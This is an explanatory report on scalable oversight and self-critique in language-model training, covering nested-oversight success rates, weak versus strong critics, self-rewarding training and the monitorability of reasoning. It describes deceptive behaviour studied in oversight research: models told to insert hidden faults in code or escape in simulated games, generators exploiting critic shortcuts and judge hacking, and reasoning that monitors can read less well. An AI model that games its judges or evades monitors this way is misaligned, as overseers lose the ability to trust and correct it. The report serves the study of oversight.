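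| Game | Overseer's task | Which side gains more from general ability | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate fault in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, so the judge's decision is almost useless at this distance.

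These rates already assume the best number of steps in nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, both sides gain equally from general ability, and the target is 800 points stronger. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so all four succeed 0.76⁴ ≈ 33% of the time. Without the initial advantage, extra steps don't help, because the added chances of failure outweigh the better odds at each step.

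The predictions are rough because the models came from 2024 and early 2025, the researchers told them to act deceptively instead of training them to, and the calculation treats each step as independent. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did better mainly because their altered programs worked more often, not because the faults were better hidden.

The laws also don't cover self-critique. A model that reviews its own work is as capable as the model it reviews, but the formula assumes two opponents, and a self-critic has no separate incentive to find the fault. In three of the games, the overseer also works without a capable critic. Elasky and colleagues showed that a critic as strong as the proposer can help a weaker judge, so the success rates for an unaided overseer don't limit what a judge with such a critic can do.

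### How small a critic can be

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* offers more encouraging evidence that a weaker critic can still help. On AIME problems, its critic solved only 40% alone, compared with 71.7% for the proposer, yet the critic's comments slightly improved the proposer's answers. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more thoroughly in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*. They used separate models for the answer, the critique and the revision, and varied the size of one while keeping the other two at 32 billion parameters.

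The table shows results for six Qwen3 models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. The middle columns give the difference between the best and worst scores as the size of each model changed. The last column shows how much the smallest critic added to the score compared with revision without critique, averaged over different sizes of proposer and then of reviser.

| Task | Changing the proposer | Changing the critic | Changing the reviser | Adding the smallest critic |
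|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 and 10.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 and 5.2 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 8.0 and 7.9 |
| Making programs faster | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 and 11.1 |
| Completing a story | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 and 4.0 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task, and the reviser's mattered most. A reviser that was too small could make the answer worse than the first draft. Yang and colleagues conclude that performance is highly insensitive to the critic's size. That is fair for story completion but too strong for meeting plans and summaries, where scores varied by 8 or 9 points with the critic's size.

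One meeting plan gave Ronald 60 minutes when he needed 75, and started Nancy's meeting at 10:50, although she was only available from 11:15. The smallest critic flagged only the first error, while the 32-billion-parameter critic flagged both. A capable reviser may find the second error once a comment prompts it to reread the constraints, but a person who read only the smallest critic's comment would not know about it.

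Wang (2026) reports the opposite experience in *TraceForge*, which trains a generator to write the reasoning that might lead to a given answer, in the style of a particular family of models. A critic has to distinguish this text from the family's genuine reasoning. Wang first assumed that a smaller critic could judge a larger generator, but within a few hundred training steps the critic had learned shortcuts. It still scored well on held-out examples, but the generator could learn nothing from its verdicts. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator.

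The weak critic's comments go to a stronger model, which works out how to use them, so even a vague comment about a missing condition can be enough. TraceForge's critic resembles the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. It judges whether text looks genuine, not whether the reasoning is correct, and its verdict directly determines what the generator learns. If the critic relied on a favourite phrase or the length of the text, the generator could learn to change only that feature.

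TraceForge is therefore a warning about using a small critic's verdict as a reward, not a direct test of whether weak critics can find errors. Wang gives no results for a range of critic sizes. Yang and colleagues tested untrained critics that advised a large reviser, so their results don't show that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could supply the reward for training one with 32 billion.

### When the model supplies its own reward

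If no answer key exists, a developer can use the model's own judgement as the reward. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) popularized this idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model, based on Meta's Llama 2, wrote several answers to each request and scored them out of five. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, and repeated the process with the updated model as the judge. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of general requests rose from about 10% to about 20%. However, its answers also more than doubled in length, and the win rate may partly reflect a preference for longer answers in the separate model that judged the test.

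Song and colleagues studied repeated self-training on mathematics, where they could measure accuracy. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. A single answer became more likely to be right, but a set of many attempts became less likely to include a right answer. The researchers suggest that the checker rejected unusual correct answers, so training made the model stop producing them. The models also rated their own answers leniently, and on a scale from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

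Other methods reward a model for confidence or consistency without asking it to judge anything. One samples a group of answers to the same question and gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one. Suppose a model answers 12 in 60% of attempts and 15 in the rest. Training will push it towards always answering 12. If 12 is right, its accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, and if 15 is right, it falls from 40% to zero. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this sharpening, because training strengthens preferences the model already has.

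He and colleagues tested several such rewards and found that performance always rose at first and later fell. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's confidence had matched its accuracy before training. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse. In early tests, a form of self-verification also avoided it on problems where checking takes much less work than solving. They excluded general self-rewarding methods from their analysis, so their results don't show that written self-critique must fail in the same way.

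More recent systems tie the model's judgements of its own work to results that can be checked. In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on open-ended tasks such as creative writing by having it compare pairs of its own answers using written criteria, and the comparisons set the reward. Moonshot also kept training the critic on problems with verifiable answers, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to tasks without them.

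*AudioRSI* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward in a model that reasons about sound. A copy of the model compares each line of reasoning with the others in its group, and

reward = outcome + α × average result of the comparisons

The outcome reward depends on whether the final answer is right, and α sets the weight of the self-critique. If α is small, correct answers will usually get a higher reward than wrong ones, but the self-critique may still have more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and the critic ranks them consistently, so that they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their three comparisons. GRPO's standard formula gives them advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive α, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. When a question is easy enough that every answer is correct, the model's own preferences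 would therefore supply the whole training signal.

Comparing answers may be easier than scoring them individually. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses comparisons to train models on writing and other tasks that have no verifiable answer. The trained model's answers beat the original's 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, rising steadily to 75.2% at 14 billion. This fits the view that larger models can make better use of their own judgement. However, a win rate only measures which answers a judge preferred, and self-training can also teach a model to produce answers that suit a judge with similar preferences.

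Even an accurate self-critic can fail as a reward. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on tasks that required following rules as well as reaching a goal. The agent's own model, used as a critic, caught every violation that a fixed rule could detect, but it also flagged about 6% of acceptable cases. When all the attempts at a task had failed, the agent learned nothing from the critic's reward, while the fixed rule worked in every run. Freezing the critic's weights made no difference, so the paper attributes the failure to the false alarms rather than to a change in the critic's standards.

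A 6% false-alarm rate can matter a lot when violations are rare. If 2% of an agent's actions break a rule, a critic that catches every violation will flag those 2 in every 100 actions, plus about 6 of the other 98, so three quarters of its objections are false. A person reviewing the flagged actions can discard the false alarms, but training acts on all of them. This is consistent with *RLVP*, which found the self-critic useful for detecting problems after the fact, including some that no simple rule could express.

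A critic trained for the purpose can sometimes replace an outside test for a while. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), the critic predicts whether a proposed change to a machine learning system will improve its results, so that the change doesn't have to be tested in an expensive experiment. The critic votes several times on each idea, and the proposer earns +1 if most votes predict an improvement and −1 if not. The proposer kept improving on some tasks without any experiments during its training. More votes made the reward more reliable but took more compute, so the researchers settled on 16 per idea.

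Written criteria become less useful as the proposer changes. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) cites measurements in which 17% to 26% of criteria were saturated, meaning nearly every answer met them, and 20% to 33% were dead, meaning almost none did. Neither kind helps tell the answers in a group apart. Someone has to replace them, and if the model does it, it can shift the standard towards what it already does well.

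*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) takes the most pessimistic position. It argues that a verifier has to be accurate, cheap and resistant to a proposer trained to fool it, and that only formal domains such as computer-checked proofs, running programs and games with fixed rules have verifiers of this kind. The paper first considers the simpler case of best-of-n selection. If the answers' true quality and the checker's scores both follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

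average quality of the selected answer = ρ × average quality of the best of n answers

Here quality is the number of standard deviations above the average answer. The best of eight answers is 1.42 standard deviations above average, so selecting with a checker with ρ = 0.5 gives an answer 0.71 above average. In this model, an imperfect checker loses part of the gain from sampling but never makes the answers worse. Training can do more damage because it changes the answers themselves, which can lead to judge hacking.

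The paper also claims that a model can't surpass its judge's ability to tell good answers from bad. The evidence from weaker judges doesn't support a limit that strict. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, for instance, selection by a weak judge made a stronger model's puzzle answers about 20 points more accurate. Caution is much better justified when training continues for a long time and no outside check can show that accuracy has begun to fall.

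### What a supervisor can still read

Merging the critic into the proposer means that the critic improves whenever the proposer does, so nobody has to find a stronger reviewer for each new model. *AudioRSI* uses a copy of the proposer as its critic partly for this reason. A self-critic may also have information that an outside reviewer lacks, such as which step of a proof the model was unsure about. However, Saunders and colleagues found that models' critiques don't always include the flaws the models can detect.

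A developer can reward a separate critic for finding faults and the proposer for avoiding them, and can freeze one of them to see whether the other has changed. If one model does both jobs and becomes more lenient, its answers and its standard for judging them can decline together, so its self-assessments would look stable. Separate models can also drift in the same direction, especially if they share training data, but comparing them at least gives the developer a chance to notice.

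*RefCritic* (2025) offers some evidence for using a separate critic. Its trained critics raised a proposer's accuracy on AIME 2025 problems by 6.8% and 7.2% after one revision, more than self-critique did. But these critics had learned from the success of earlier revisions, and a self-critic with the same training might have done equally well.

When training removes the written critique, the supervisor mainly loses a claim to test. A supervisor who can read the comment about the empty list can confirm it just as easily whether a separate critic or the proposer wrote it. Without the comment, the supervisor receives only the finished function and has to think of the empty list without help.

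A model may raise and answer objections in its reasoning before it gives its final answer, so reading that reasoning might help with this problem. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was less monitorable than before, meaning that a monitor could learn less about the model's behaviour by reading it. This suggests that a developer shouldn't count on reasoning to remain a reliable record of the objections a model considered, though it doesn't show that Astra criticises itself poorly.

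People outside the company often can't read the model's reasoning. Wang notes that some leading developers now provide only an answer or a short summary of how the model reached it. A reviewer would want to see any objection that the model raised and wrongly dismissed, but a summary may leave it out.

A supervisor can ask the finished model to criticise its answer in a new conversation. This produces a readable critique, but requires the extra computation that internalising the critique was supposed to save. The new critique also isn't a record of what shaped the original answer. If the model has learned to avoid empty-list errors without describing them, its later explanation may be correct, but the supervisor still has to check it as a new claim.

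### What each arrangement costs

Suppose all the models are the same size, and an answer takes 1,000 tokens, a critique 200 and a revision 1,000. The critic objects to 40% of answers, and the proposer revises only those. The table shows the average number of tokens the models generate per request.

| Arrangement | Answer | Critique | Revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
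| Self-critique written in the response | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Distilled model with no written critique | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Combining the critic and proposer into one model doesn't by itself reduce the number of tokens generated, because the model still has to write the critique. It does save memory, and it avoids having a separate critic process the request and answer before starting the critique.

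Using a much smaller critic reduces the total computation from 1,600 proposer tokens for self-critique to the equivalent of about 1,404. Computation per generated token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so 200 tokens from a 0.6-billion-parameter critic take about as much computation as four from a 32-billion-parameter proposer. This estimate assumes that the small critic raises no more objections than the large one. If its false alarms increased the share of revised answers from 40% to 60%, the total would be 1,604, slightly more than for self-critique.

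The distilled model uses the least compute per request, but someone has to generate its training data. If this takes 50 million tokens of answers, critiques and revisions, and each later request saves 600, the savings match the tokens spent after about 83,000 requests, not counting the compute for training itself. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but a laboratory working on a few hundred difficult proofs never would, and it has more reason to spend tokens on critiques it can read. The saving also shrinks if the distilled model compensates with longer reasoning, as Ruan and colleagues' critique-trained model appeared to do.

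### What laboratories say they use

Public accounts more often describe combining a proposer with separate checks than merging proposer and critic completely. DeepSeek and Moonshot each trained one model as both proposer and critic, but DeepSeek still ran separate checks on its hardest proofs. NVIDIA's olympiad system also used separate checks, and OpenAI kept CriticGPT as a separate model.

These accounts cover particular projects, mostly in mathematics, and some are more than a year old. Davidson and colleagues point out that the training methods behind leading models are largely secret. So outsiders can't tell how much of the checking in a current commercial model comes from training on critiques, from ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, or from separate critics that run before the user sees a reply.
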